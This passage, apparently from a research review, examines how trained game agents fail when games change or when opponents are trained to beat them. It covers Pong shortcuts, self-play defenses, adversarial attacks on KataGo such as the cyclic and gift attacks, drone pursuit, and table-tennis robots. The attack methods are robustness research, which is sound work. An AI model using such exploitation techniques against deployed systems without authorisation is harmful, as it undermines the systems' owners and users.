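A network that reads raw pixels must learn to identify the ball and paddles. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents whose input already marks the objects. Two kinds received images in which simple masks marked the objects and removed the background. Against the lazy enemy, their Pong scores fell from 18 to 12 and from 19 to 12, while PPO's score on ordinary images fell from 18 to −15.

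This drop is much smaller, but the reason is unclear. The masks show the enemy paddle, so the agents could still use the shortcut. The agents with masks had also trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so they may have adapted less to the script's behavior.

Another kind of agent, SCoBots, uses decision trees based on concepts that people can read, such as the distance between two objects. It had the smallest overall drop across all the games, about 20 percent. As expected, agents that work with objects coped well with color changes, but most changes to gameplay caused them large losses. Blüml and colleagues conclude that seeing objects helps but is not enough.

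### Is it fair to change the game?

One could object that these tests penalize agents for doing what they were trained to do. The designers rewarded points in one particular game, and following the enemy paddle earns points there. Failing in a different game doesn't mean an agent failed at the task it was trained for.

Blüml and colleagues reply that the changes are simplifications and that people cope with them. This answers the complaint that the altered games are too difficult, but only partly answers the complaint that they are unfair, because people have a lifetime of experience with balls and moving objects, while the networks have seen only one game. Whether the test is fair depends on what someone wants to claim about the agent. The original score is enough to show that it beats the Atari script, but not that it has learned to play Pong, because an agent that can't return a ball unless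 the opponent's paddle follows it hasn't learned the game.

The lazy enemy also has a justification that many other variations lack, because it is close to an attack that a legal opponent could make without any training. In two-player Pong, a player can hold the paddle still while the ball flies away. If two perfect players would break even, an agent that scores −15 against this opponent has an exploitability of at least 15 points a game. Turning a character red in Boxing can't be interpreted this way, since no opponent could do it by playing.

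In *JAXtari*, a set of rebuilt Atari games from the same research group, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) again found that PPO agents performed worse under most changes, this time in 15 games. But they also warn that some changes alter the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean the agent is flawed. They recommend reporting changes to a game's appearance, rules and rewards separately.

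The drop in Pong performance may not prove that agents follow the enemy paddle. During training, the ball was rarely far from the enemy's height, so a frozen paddle creates combinations of positions that the network has hardly seen. These might disrupt even a network that relies mainly on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which hiding the enemy also left agents unable to catch the ball, but a missing paddle is just as unfamiliar. Recording where the agents miss would help settle the question. Agents that copy the enemy should miss toward the enemy's height and still return balls that arrive there, like the second shot in the table of four shots. Agents that are only disrupted by the unfamiliar positions should miss in no particular direction.

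### Does robustness need randomness?

Greydanus and colleagues blamed their agent's fragility on the game always responding in the same way. Many researchers had similarly suspected that randomness might be essential to coevolution, because its best-known successes included backgammon, where dice force players into varied positions.

*Co-evolution, Determinism and Robustness* (Blair, Sklar and Funes, 1998) tested this with Tron. In this game, two motorcycles move at constant speed, turn only at right angles and leave walls behind them, and the first to crash loses. Tron has no randomness, so if the same two programs play twice, the games are identical.

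Each network had eight inputs for the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, five hidden units, and three outputs for left, right and straight. Training kept a single champion:

1. Copy the champion and add random noise to its weights.
2. Let this mutant play the champion.
3. If the mutant wins, move the champion's weights part of the way toward the mutant's.

If a weight is 1.0 in the champion and 1.6 in a winning mutant, moving the champion's weight a third of the way toward the mutant's makes it 1.2. Small steps like this should preserve most of what the champion does well.

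Blair and colleagues tested the networks against five strong programs that had evolved by playing people over the internet and took no part in the training. One network moved a third of the way at each step and trained for 50,000 generations, gradually improving until it won about 70 percent of its games. The version saved at generation 40,500 beat all five programs. Another network moved halfway at each step and trained for only 1,200 generations. It filled the screen with slow spirals whoever it was playing, beat two of the programs and lost almost every game to the other three.

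The successful network shows that coevolution can produce a fairly versatile player in a game without dice, but there is little evidence for a stronger claim. The two networks differed in both step size and length of training, so Blair and colleagues could only conjecture that smaller steps helped. The version that beat all five programs was the best of about 500 saved versions, and without randomness each match amounts to a single game.

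Training in Tron also involved randomness, since every mutant was a random variation of the champion. The champion therefore kept meeting slightly different opponents under the same rules. This variety may be what matters, and a Pong agent that trains against the Atari script doesn't get it.

Atari tests usually add randomness by having the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action. If the chance of a repeat is one in four, a sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, will run as planned only about 0.3 percent of the time (0.75²⁰). An agent that wins by precise timing alone, as Greydanus and colleagues believed theirs did, should struggle with these random repeats.

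But the agents whose performance collapsed against the lazy enemy in 2025 had trained with these random repeats. The repeats disrupt the agent's paddle but not the enemy's, so an agent can still infer the ball's height from the enemy's paddle. Removing the shortcut requires opponents that do not always follow the ball, which an agent may face in self-play.

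## Can training against attackers remove the weaknesses, and does scale help?

A developer can train an opponent to find a controller's weaknesses, then train the controller against that opponent. Gleave and colleagues tried this with one of their simulated robots, but a newly trained attacker still beat the robot. Czempin and Gleave add that the robot also played worse against its ordinary opponent afterwards. Researchers have since tried more varied practice opponents, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and much stronger programs.

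### Practicing Pong against earlier selves

*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) trained deep Q-networks to play Atari Pong against earlier copies of themselves instead of the game's scripted opponent. It used a version of the game in which programs can control both paddles. Because the court is symmetric, mirroring the screen let one network play on either side.

They compared two ways of choosing the opponent:

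- *Pool* keeps the five most recent saved copies of the agent and picks one of them at random. It saves a new copy every 250,000 steps.
- *Chainer* uses only the agent's immediate predecessor. The chain starts with a standard agent that trained against the script for 45 million steps. A new network learns from scratch to beat it, and once it wins by an average of more than 15 points over ten games, it becomes the opponent for its own successor.

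Neither scheme includes a dedicated attacker. He and colleagues used attackers only for testing. They froze an agent, trained a new opponent against it for 6 million steps and recorded the opponent's score. A low score therefore means only that the agent is hard to beat with that much training.

Against the standard agent, the attackers reached the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps. They scored less against the Pool and Chainer agents, especially the later versions. The seventh Chainer agent also beat the standard agent by 20 points on average, although only the first agent in the chain had trained against it, so the chain had not lost the ability to beat it. The final Pool agent beat the standard agent by 20.4 points after 25 million steps of training, little more than half as many as the standard agent had, so longer training can't explain the difference.

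He and colleagues also checked whether the networks contained better information about the ball. They fitted a linear formula to the 512 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to predict where the ball would arrive on the agent's side. On a court 82 pixels high, the typical error was about 17 pixels for the standard agent, 15 for Pool and 14 for Chainer. Always guessing the average arrival point would give an error of about 22 pixels, going by the published figures. The self-trained agents therefore represented the ball's path only modestly better. These results also don't show whether the networks use the information, and He and colleagues did not try freezing the enemy paddle, which would have tested for the shortcut directly.

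### A population of practice opponents

Earlier versions of an agent may all share the same weaknesses, so Czempin and Gleave trained each victim against a population of separate opponents, which started from different random weights. They alternated between training the opponents against the victim and training the victim against all the opponents. Every opponent trained for as many steps as the victim, so training with *n* opponents took *n* + 1 times as many steps as training the victim alone. They then froze the victim and trained new attackers against it.

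In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Victims from ordinary self-play trained for 25 million steps, and attackers needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Training victims against larger populations of opponents generally slowed the attack, though each increase in population size helped less than the one before. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play. This defense requires training 81 networks for 25 million steps each, about 2 billion steps in total, but adds perhaps 15 million steps to the attacker's training.

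Attackers trained for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, the attackers got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end of the experiment these undefended victims looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play victim is less stable. A real attacker would keep its best version, so the time to first success is a more useful measure than the result at the end of training.

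The defense worked better in Simple Push, the game with two landmarks and a channel for meaningless signals. Attackers did no better than the victim's ordinary opponents when they trained for as long as the victim, and only slightly better when they trained for twice as long. Two practice opponents gave as much protection as 16. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. The method might work in complex games if the number of opponents has to grow with the number of broad strategies, but if it has to grow with the number of possible situations, there would soon be too many opponents to train.

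They also argue that a defense can be worthwhile even if it only makes attacks take more effort. For example, a company that offers a controller as an online service can limit how many games anyone plays against it.

### Fresh attackers in Street Fighter

Ding's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, compares more elaborate training methods on Street Fighter II, a 1990s fighting game. Both players control the same character, Ryu, and see the game as screen images. Every method started from a network that had already trained against the game's hardest computer-controlled opponent. Ding then took the highest-rated player from each method, froze it, and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

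The table gives the exploiter's win rate against players on the left and right of the screen, averaged over three runs. The training steps are approximate and exclude the shared starting phase.

| Method | Practice opponents | Training steps | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The game's computer player only | None | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | The current rival | 46 million | 96% / 91% |
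| Two-timescale PPO | The current rival, with one side learning much more slowly | 50 million | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | All past rivals, equally often | 250 million | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | Past rivals, in proportions calculated from their results | 170 million | 97% / 88% |
| League training | Past and current rivals, plus dedicated exploiters | 640 million | 94% / 94% |

PSRO (policy-space response oracles) treats the saved players as the possible moves in a small game, finds the best mixture of them for each side, and trains a new player against the other side's mixture.

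Ding uses "exploitability" to mean the exploiter's win rate. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and there are no draws, a victim that loses 94 percent of its games averages −0.88, so its exploitability in the stricter sense is at least 0.88 out of a possible 1.

Ding concludes that training against other learners makes a player more robust. The figures support this for players on the right side, but on the left the improvement is only a few points, and there is none with fictitious self-play. The trained exploiter beat every player far more than half the time.

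The league result is the most informative for this question because league training already includes attackers. The league's *main exploiters* train only to beat the main player, which in turn practices against them. At one point in training, the left-side main player was beating all but one of its opponents in the league, but a newly trained exploiter still won 94 percent of games against the finished player. The league's left-side player was also almost as easy to exploit as the one trained with independent PPO, despite having a rating of 1,682 compared with 1,082.

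The trained players blocked some human attacks, but people could also beat them fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks well. However, the game's own computer player had a higher rating than most of the trained players, so their weaknesses might just reflect limited skill. Limited skill doesn't explain the weaknesses of Go programs.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

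In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one color form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is the strongest Go program with publicly available code. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore continuations before each move. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the search evaluates.

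Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo by freezing it and training an opponent to beat it, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the robots. Their two main changes were to have the attacker search ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and to train it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, moving on to stronger ones as it improved.

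A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained led KataGo to pass while it was behind under the computer rules. This attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did no searching. They then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained a new one against the corrected program.

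The new attacker found the *cyclic attack*, which has three stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of connected stones.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo treats the ring as safe.
3. The attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

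KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. A human amateur could easily escape by capturing the small group inside the ring.

The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

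One of the team, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

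The computer attacker did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. It had learned to predict KataGo's replies, and other programs reply differently. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a new program, so an automatic attacker's failure against that program is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Three defenses and the attacks that followed

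In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with a cyclic attack in progress. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when the network used only 32 search visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same network using 4,096 visits a move.

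*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses against new attackers trained for each defended program.

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
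| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's December 2023 network is estimated to be superhuman at 64 visits. The May 2024 network searched about a thousand times that many visits and still lost 56 percent of its games to its attacker, a very weak player. By then, KataGo's developers had added positions from the two attacks on the December network to its training. The May network did worse against its attacker than the December network had against its own, but the attackers were different, so this doesn't show that the extra training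 made it weaker.

Training KataGo against one kind of attack did not protect it from another. In the *gift attack*, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture.

Tseng and colleagues' second defense was an arms race in which they trained KataGo against the original attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the new attackers beat the earlier versions of KataGo.

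This is clear historical progress on both sides, without the cycling seen in the predator and prey robots, but it did not produce a robust program. An attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds learned to win 81 percent of games against the defended program at 512 visits, using less than 5 percent of the computing that had gone into that program. More search helped against this attacker, which won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, but the attacker from the final round still won 42 percent at 65,536 visits.

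The arms race also weakened the program's ordinary play. The original, undefended KataGo won 66 percent of games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

The last defense used a different network design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points, layer by layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a *transformer*, in which every point can exchange information directly with every other point. The program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, a new version of the attacker won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

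### Why the fixes do not spread

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, offered an early explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 forum post. He suspected that the network evaluates whether a group is safe by passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. This simple method would be right in more than 99.9 percent of positions, so training would do little to push the network toward a better one. When a group's stones form a ring, the network might count the same empty points repeatedly and overestimate how much room the group has. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the problem came from the convolutional design combined with a lack of examples.

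The transformer experiment counts against blaming the convolutional design, but the lack of examples remains a good explanation. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defense experiments, Wu points out that rings can differ in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in what is inside them, and in which other groups are nearby, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary positions are just as varied, but self-play produces many of them and few rings. Each attacker settles on one or two combinations that work, so a defender trained against it encounters only a tiny fraction of them.

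Wu gives a similar explanation for the gift attack. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule against repetition, because the rule hardly ever affects the best move and the shape the attacker uses is usually harmless. When Wu changed the version of the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same.

These accounts fit what happened to the simpler controllers, which also failed in situations that their training rarely produced. Training against attackers adds a few such situations. This works well if the network generalizes from them, as a person does after seeing one or two rings, but KataGo mostly learned the particular cases.

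### Developments since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original cyclic attacker, the attack's success rate fell from 70.44 percent against a purely convolutional network to 23.91 percent against the mixed one, which reads rings better. But Ju and colleagues used existing games instead of training a new attacker against their network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is fairly easy to defend against.

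KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger in normal games and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Testing whether they resist cyclic attacks would require training new attackers against them.

At least one top player still considers the weakness open. Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be stupid, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026). He said messy play that the program follows until it collapses can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones. His description matches the cyclic attack, but it is a player's remark, not a controlled test.

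A more widely reported human victory is not evidence of the same weakness. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start and hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, which is ordinary good play.

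### What more search, training and size buy

More search makes KataGo harder to attack, but only gradually. Increasing the search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the original attacker's win rate from 97 to 72 percent. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

More training has made KataGo harder to beat, but attacking it still takes relatively little computing. Between June 2022 and May 2024, the total computing used to train KataGo's best network almost doubled, from about 21,700 to 41,500 days on a single V100 graphics chip, and the later network had trained on cyclic positions for 17 months. The best attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97 to 75 percent. Training that attacker still took about a tenth as much computing as training KataGo, and most of that went into the earlier attackers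 it started from. The additional training took only about 290 days on the same chip, or 0.7 percent of KataGo's total, by Tseng and colleagues' figures, so anyone who already has an old attacker can update it with little computing.

A larger network doesn't guarantee robustness either. The original attacker's network has about a million weights, close to the size of Karpathy's Pong network, while the KataGo network it beat has about 47 million. These are rough counts based on the main layers of each network. The attacker doesn't rely on its own network alone, however, because it also uses KataGo's network during its search.

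Trained attackers beat defended players in Laser Tag, where the victims were simple, and in Go, where they were far better than any human. In both games, the defenses made attacks harder but still possible. The Go results answer the objection that victims in the small-network experiments lost only because they were poor players.

These results are far from showing that every large system has such weaknesses. None of the experiments changed only the size of the network. KataGo differs from a Pong network in its game, its training and its use of search, so comparing the two can't show how size alone affects robustness. The superhuman victims were also all Go programs, and most or all of them learned by similar forms of self-play. Wang and colleagues accept that such programs might be unusually vulnerable.

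Other training methods might do better. Both Go papers recommend trying methods designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, some of which have produced very strong players of poker and of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Both papers also recommend trying PSRO, but in Ding's Street Fighter experiment a fresh exploiter beat the PSRO player in 88 to 97 percent of games. That player had trained for only about 170 million steps, and PSRO's theoretical advantage depends on finding a good response to the existing players in every round, which is hard in a game that complex.

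## Do the findings hold on physical robots?

Almost all the players discussed so far existed only in software, where every command takes effect exactly according to the rules. A robot's motors lag, its sensors make errors, and its surroundings never quite match the simulator. These problems can eliminate fragile tactics, as Floreano and colleagues believed happened with their predator and prey robots in the 1990s, but they can also cause a controller that played well in simulation to fail.

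The TurtleBots used to test MADR drove at only half a meter per second. In 2026, researchers reported results for both kinds of game on much faster machines, with a drone chasing another drone and a robot arm playing table tennis against professionals.

### Training two drones against each other

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a drone to catch another drone in a net. Such a drone could remove an intruder from restricted airspace without making it crash. The net is rigid and circular, and the pursuer makes a catch when the evader's center comes close enough to it. They gave the drones equal maneuverability because a single pursuer can't catch a faster evader.

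Each drone has its own network with two hidden layers of 256 units and roughly 74,000 weights, far fewer than a plain Pong network has. The inputs are the drone's own velocity and orientation, the opponent's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the ground and the edges of the arena. The network has no memory. A hundred times a second, it sets the drone's total thrust and its target rotation speed around each axis.

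The table shows the main rewards.

| Event | Pursuer | Evader |
|---|---|---|
| Catch | +10 | −10 |
| Each meter between the evader and the net, per step | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Crashing or leaving the arena | −30 | −30 |
| Touching the other drone's body, per step | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Flying close to the edge of the arena | None | A penalty that rises steeply |

A chase lasts at most 1,000 steps, or ten seconds, so a pursuer that stays 5 meters away throughout loses 5 points. The penalty for a crash is three times the reward for a catch. Neither drone gains anything when the other crashes, so the game isn't exactly zero-sum. Gavin and colleagues chose this rule so that the drones would learn to chase and escape instead of forcing each other to crash.

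Both networks learned at the same time with PPO, each against the latest version of the other. Training took about an hour and 35 minutes at 350,000 steps per second, or about 2 billion steps. The study's text also gives 2 billion, but its table of settings lists 4 billion, possibly because the table counts the two drones' steps separately.

During training, the pursuer improved first, because the penalty near the edges slowed the evader's learning, but it overfitted to a predictable target. Once the evader learned to fly fast, the pursuer could no longer catch it and scored much lower. The pursuer then found a new way to catch the evader, and the two kept adapting to each other until their scores leveled off.

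Gavin and colleagues suggest that the drones were approaching a Nash equilibrium. Level scores are weak evidence for this, because scores can also stay level while both sides keep changing, as Miller and Cliff found with their pursuers and evaders.

### The target that stays still

Gavin and colleagues tested the drones in simulation against other opponents that followed simple rules. A pursuer using *pure pursuit* flies straight toward the evader's current position, while one using *fast-response proportional navigation* follows a missile-guidance rule adapted to targets that maneuver. One evader hovers in place, and the other flies as if the pursuer and the walls repelled it.

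The large arena measured 40 by 40 by 14 meters and the small one 8 by 8 by 5. Networks were trained separately for each arena. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 chases that ended in a catch. The last column shows how often only the pursuer crashed when it chased the trained evader.

| Arena and pursuer | Hovering evader | Moving rule-based evader | Trained evader | Pursuer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
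| Large: pure pursuit | 100 | 15.9 | 24.6 | 73.5 |
| Large: proportional navigation | 97.5 | 68.8 | 49.2 | 27.1 |
| Large: trained pursuer | 20.7 | 34.0 | 66.5 | 17.2 |
| Small: pure pursuit | 96.4 | 19.5 | 58.3 | 39.3 |
| Small: proportional navigation | 97.4 | 19.6 | 37.7 | 59.8 |
| Small: trained pursuer | 90.7 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 14.2 |

The trained pursuer was the best at catching the trained evader in both arenas. Part of its advantage came from avoiding the walls, which pursuit rules such as pure pursuit don't take into account. When the trained evader escaped from pure pursuit in the large arena, it was almost always because the pursuer crashed.

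The trained pursuer did far worse than either rule against a hovering drone. In the large arena, it caught the drone in only 20.7 percent of chases, while pure pursuit succeeded every time. Another 74 percent of the trained pursuer's chases reached the ten-second limit. It also caught the moving rule-based evader only half as often as proportional navigation did, so the problem was not limited to stationary targets.

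Gavin and colleagues offer two explanations. The pursuer probably never encountered a hovering evader in training, because its opponent was always trying to escape. It also has no memory, so it can detect that the evader is still but not how long it has been still, and it has to allow for a sudden escape. The lack of experience seems more important, since pure pursuit has no memory either. In the small arena, where the trained evader probably nearly stopped more often, the trained pursuer caught 90.7 percent of hovering targets.

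This result is also evidence against a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the large arena, the trained evader escaped from the trained pursuer in 31.9 percent of chases, while the hovering evader escaped in 75.6 percent. If success is measured by escapes, the evader could have more than doubled its success by hovering.

The pursuer therefore has a large weakness that anyone could exploit without training an attacker. As with the Atari agents and the frozen paddle, an easier opponent showed that the controller lacked a skill it had never needed. Gavin and colleagues say that training only against the latest opponent makes drones forget how to handle earlier strategies. They suggest self-play or training against a population of opponents instead.

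### The indoor flights

Gavin and colleagues then flew the pursuer in a real arena of 8 by 8 by 5 meters, without training it further. For safety, they simulated the evader on a ground computer that also ran the pursuer's network and sent commands to the drone by radio. A motion-capture system measured the drone's position 200 times a second. The pursuer flew for 28 seconds without crashing, and Gavin and colleagues identified seven catches from the flight logs.

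The flight shows that a network trained in simulation can control a real drone through fast maneuvers. The evader was simulated, so the flight doesn't show how the pursuer would perform against a second real drone, whose position it would have to estimate. Seven catches in one flight are also too few for a reliable catch rate. The flight used only the small arena, where the pursuer had done well against every kind of evader.

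The logs do give a measure of the gap between simulation and hardware. The simulator's prediction of the drone's horizontal velocity a hundredth of a second ahead was typically off by 0.07 meters per second. Over one second, or 100 steps, these errors would add up to about 0.7 meters per second if their directions were random, or 7 if they all had the same direction. A controller that keeps measuring the drone's state can correct most of this error, but one that carried out a long maneuver without new measurements could end up far off course.

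### DeepMind's table tennis robot

Table tennis is harder to simulate than a chase because the ball's spin changes its flight and bounce. In 2024, Google DeepMind built a robot arm that could play full matches against people it had not played before. It won 13 of 29 matches. It won every match against beginners, 55 percent against intermediate players, and none against advanced players.

*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) mentions modified rackets, special serving rules, a ban on certain shots and a restricted playing area as simplifications in earlier competitive work.

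The robot's clearest weakness was returning underspin, or backspin, which keeps the ball low after it bounces and sends it downward off the racket. As underspin increased, the robot returned far fewer balls. It had trouble reaching low balls without hitting the table, and it could not measure spin well enough during play.

The advanced players, who won every match, pointed out this weakness in interviews. This fits the idea that people can find a controller's weakness and use it to win. But they might have won anyway, since they were better players overall. A cleaner test would have been to take equally good players and tell half of them about the weakness before they played.

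### How Sony's Ace learned to play

Ace, a robot built by Sony's AI research division, plays on a full-sized court with ordinary rackets and balls. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimeters. Three more camera systems follow the logo printed on the ball to measure its spin. The arm has eight joints. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts Ace's total reaction time at about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player.

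The training is unlike that of any other player described so far, because there is no opponent. Each practice episode is a single shot in simulation:

1. The simulator sends a ball toward the robot, with a speed and spin based on recorded human shots or generated by computer.
2. Every 32 milliseconds, the network receives noisy measurements of the ball's recent positions and spin, together with the state of the arm, and chooses the next movement.
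3. The episode ends when the robot hits the ball, misses it or is about to collide with something.
4. The network gets a reward that depends on whether the ball lands on the other side of the table, and on qualities such as its speed, spin and landing place.

The training method in the research paper does not involve Ace playing against itself, although Sony AI quotes its president, Michael Spranger, as saying that the robot improves that way. Dürr and colleagues say they could not reward Ace for winning because they had no model of how people play, so they rewarded good shots instead.

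This design probably protects Ace from the kind of attack used in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, where simulated robots lost because they reacted to their opponents' strange postures. Ace's shot-making network receives no information about the opponent's body, so a player can influence it only through the ball. But the network also has no information about where the opponent is standing, and it never learns what happens after its own shot.

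### Ace against elite players and professionals

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players, who had each trained intensively for more than ten years, and two professionals from the Japanese league. The first player to reach 11 points won the game. Ace won three of its five best-of-three matches against the elite players and seven of the 13 games. It lost both best-of-five matches against the professionals, winning one game out of seven.

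Ace won mainly through consistency. The human players' winning shots were significantly faster than their ordinary returns, while Ace's were not. Ace also coped with some rare events. When a ball clipped the net, Ace changed its movement 49 milliseconds later and still returned the ball.

*Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the roboticist John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, praised the achievement but objected to its "sledgehammer techniques". He thought such extensive sensing left a person with two eyes little chance. Fast, accurate sensing may also hide tactical weaknesses, because a robot that reacts ten times as fast as its opponent can recover from a poor position.

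In December 2025, Ace beat one of two professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* (2026). It played eight more professionals between February and April 2026. The scores in the table come from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Ace's points are listed first, and semicolons separate matches.

| Date | Opponent and best world ranking | Matches won–lost by Ace | Games |
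|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 17 | Nagao (women's 195) | 3–0 | 11–4, 11–7; 11–9, 11–8; 11–5, 11–8 |
| Feb. 26 | Shiomi (women's 32), first two matches | 1–1 | 11–6, 11–4; 11–9, 10–11, 7–11 |
| Feb. 26 | Shiomi, next two matches | 2–0 | 11–7, 11–8; 11–5, 9–11, 11–0 |
| March 4 | Ono (men's 296) | 0–3 | 9–11, 7–11; 7–11, 5–11; 6–11, 5–11 |
| March 18 | Shiomi again | 2–0 | 11–10, 11–7; 11–3, 11–3 |
| March 18 | Okano (men's 179) | 2–0 | 11–5, 11–5; 11–0, 11–3 |
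| March 25 | Kihara (women's 13) | 3–0 | 11–1, 11–3; 11–6, 11–2; 11–6, 6–11, 11–5 |
| March 25 | Ryuzaki (men's 99) | 1–2 | 11–3, 11–2; 9–11, 7–11; 11–5, 7–11, 9–11 |
| March 25 | Igarashi (men's 211) | 1–1 | 11–8, 5–11, 10–11; 11–10, 11–5 |
| April 21 | Hirano (women's 5) | 2–0 | 11–6, 11–3; 11–3, 11–7 |

Ace won 17 of these 24 matches and beat every opponent except Ono at least once. The matches before March 25 were internal tests without outside umpires. With umpires present, Ace won seven of ten.

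Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but only four of ten against men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medalist, guessed after losing to Ace that it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defense. A weakness against power would be a limit on Ace's general ability, and players could benefit from it without discovering a special trick.

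Sony AI made several changes between the two sets of matches, including roughly doubling the size of the network that controls rallies, to about 4.5 million weights. That is about 3.5 times as many as Karpathy's Pong network has and about 60 times as many as each drone's network has, so Ace is not evidence about small controllers. A second network, used only in training, grew to about 51.5 million weights.

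In 2025, Ace switched between several networks to vary its play. By 2026, a single network could perform nine skills, one for each combination of three directions and three kinds of spin. Sony AI also trained the network on shots from the 2025 matches and from tests against professionals, and rewarded it for moving early to where it would hit the ball. Better physics models, stronger motors and faster ball detection also helped, so the improvement can't be credited to the larger network alone.

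### Have opponents had time to find a weakness?

Sony AI says that all eight professionals were playing Ace for the first time. This makes the wins more impressive in one way, because Ace could not be prepared for each opponent, but the professionals also had little chance to study Ace. Most of them played two to four matches on a single day, while the attackers that beat frozen controllers in simulation trained for millions of steps.

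The paper on the 2025 matches likewise says that all the players were new to Ace, but Sony AI's *Ace Research Project* lists one of the elite players, Mizuki Akagawa, as having faced it before.

If opponents could find a weakness in Ace within a few matches, it should win less often after the first. In 2026 it won six of its eight first matches against the professionals (75 percent) and 11 of the 16 later ones (69 percent), but with so few matches this difference means little.

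The individual results are also mixed. Ryuzaki lost the first match badly and then won two in a row, as a player who had worked out how to beat Ace might do. Igarashi won first and then lost. Shiomi won one match out of four in February but lost both rematches three weeks later.

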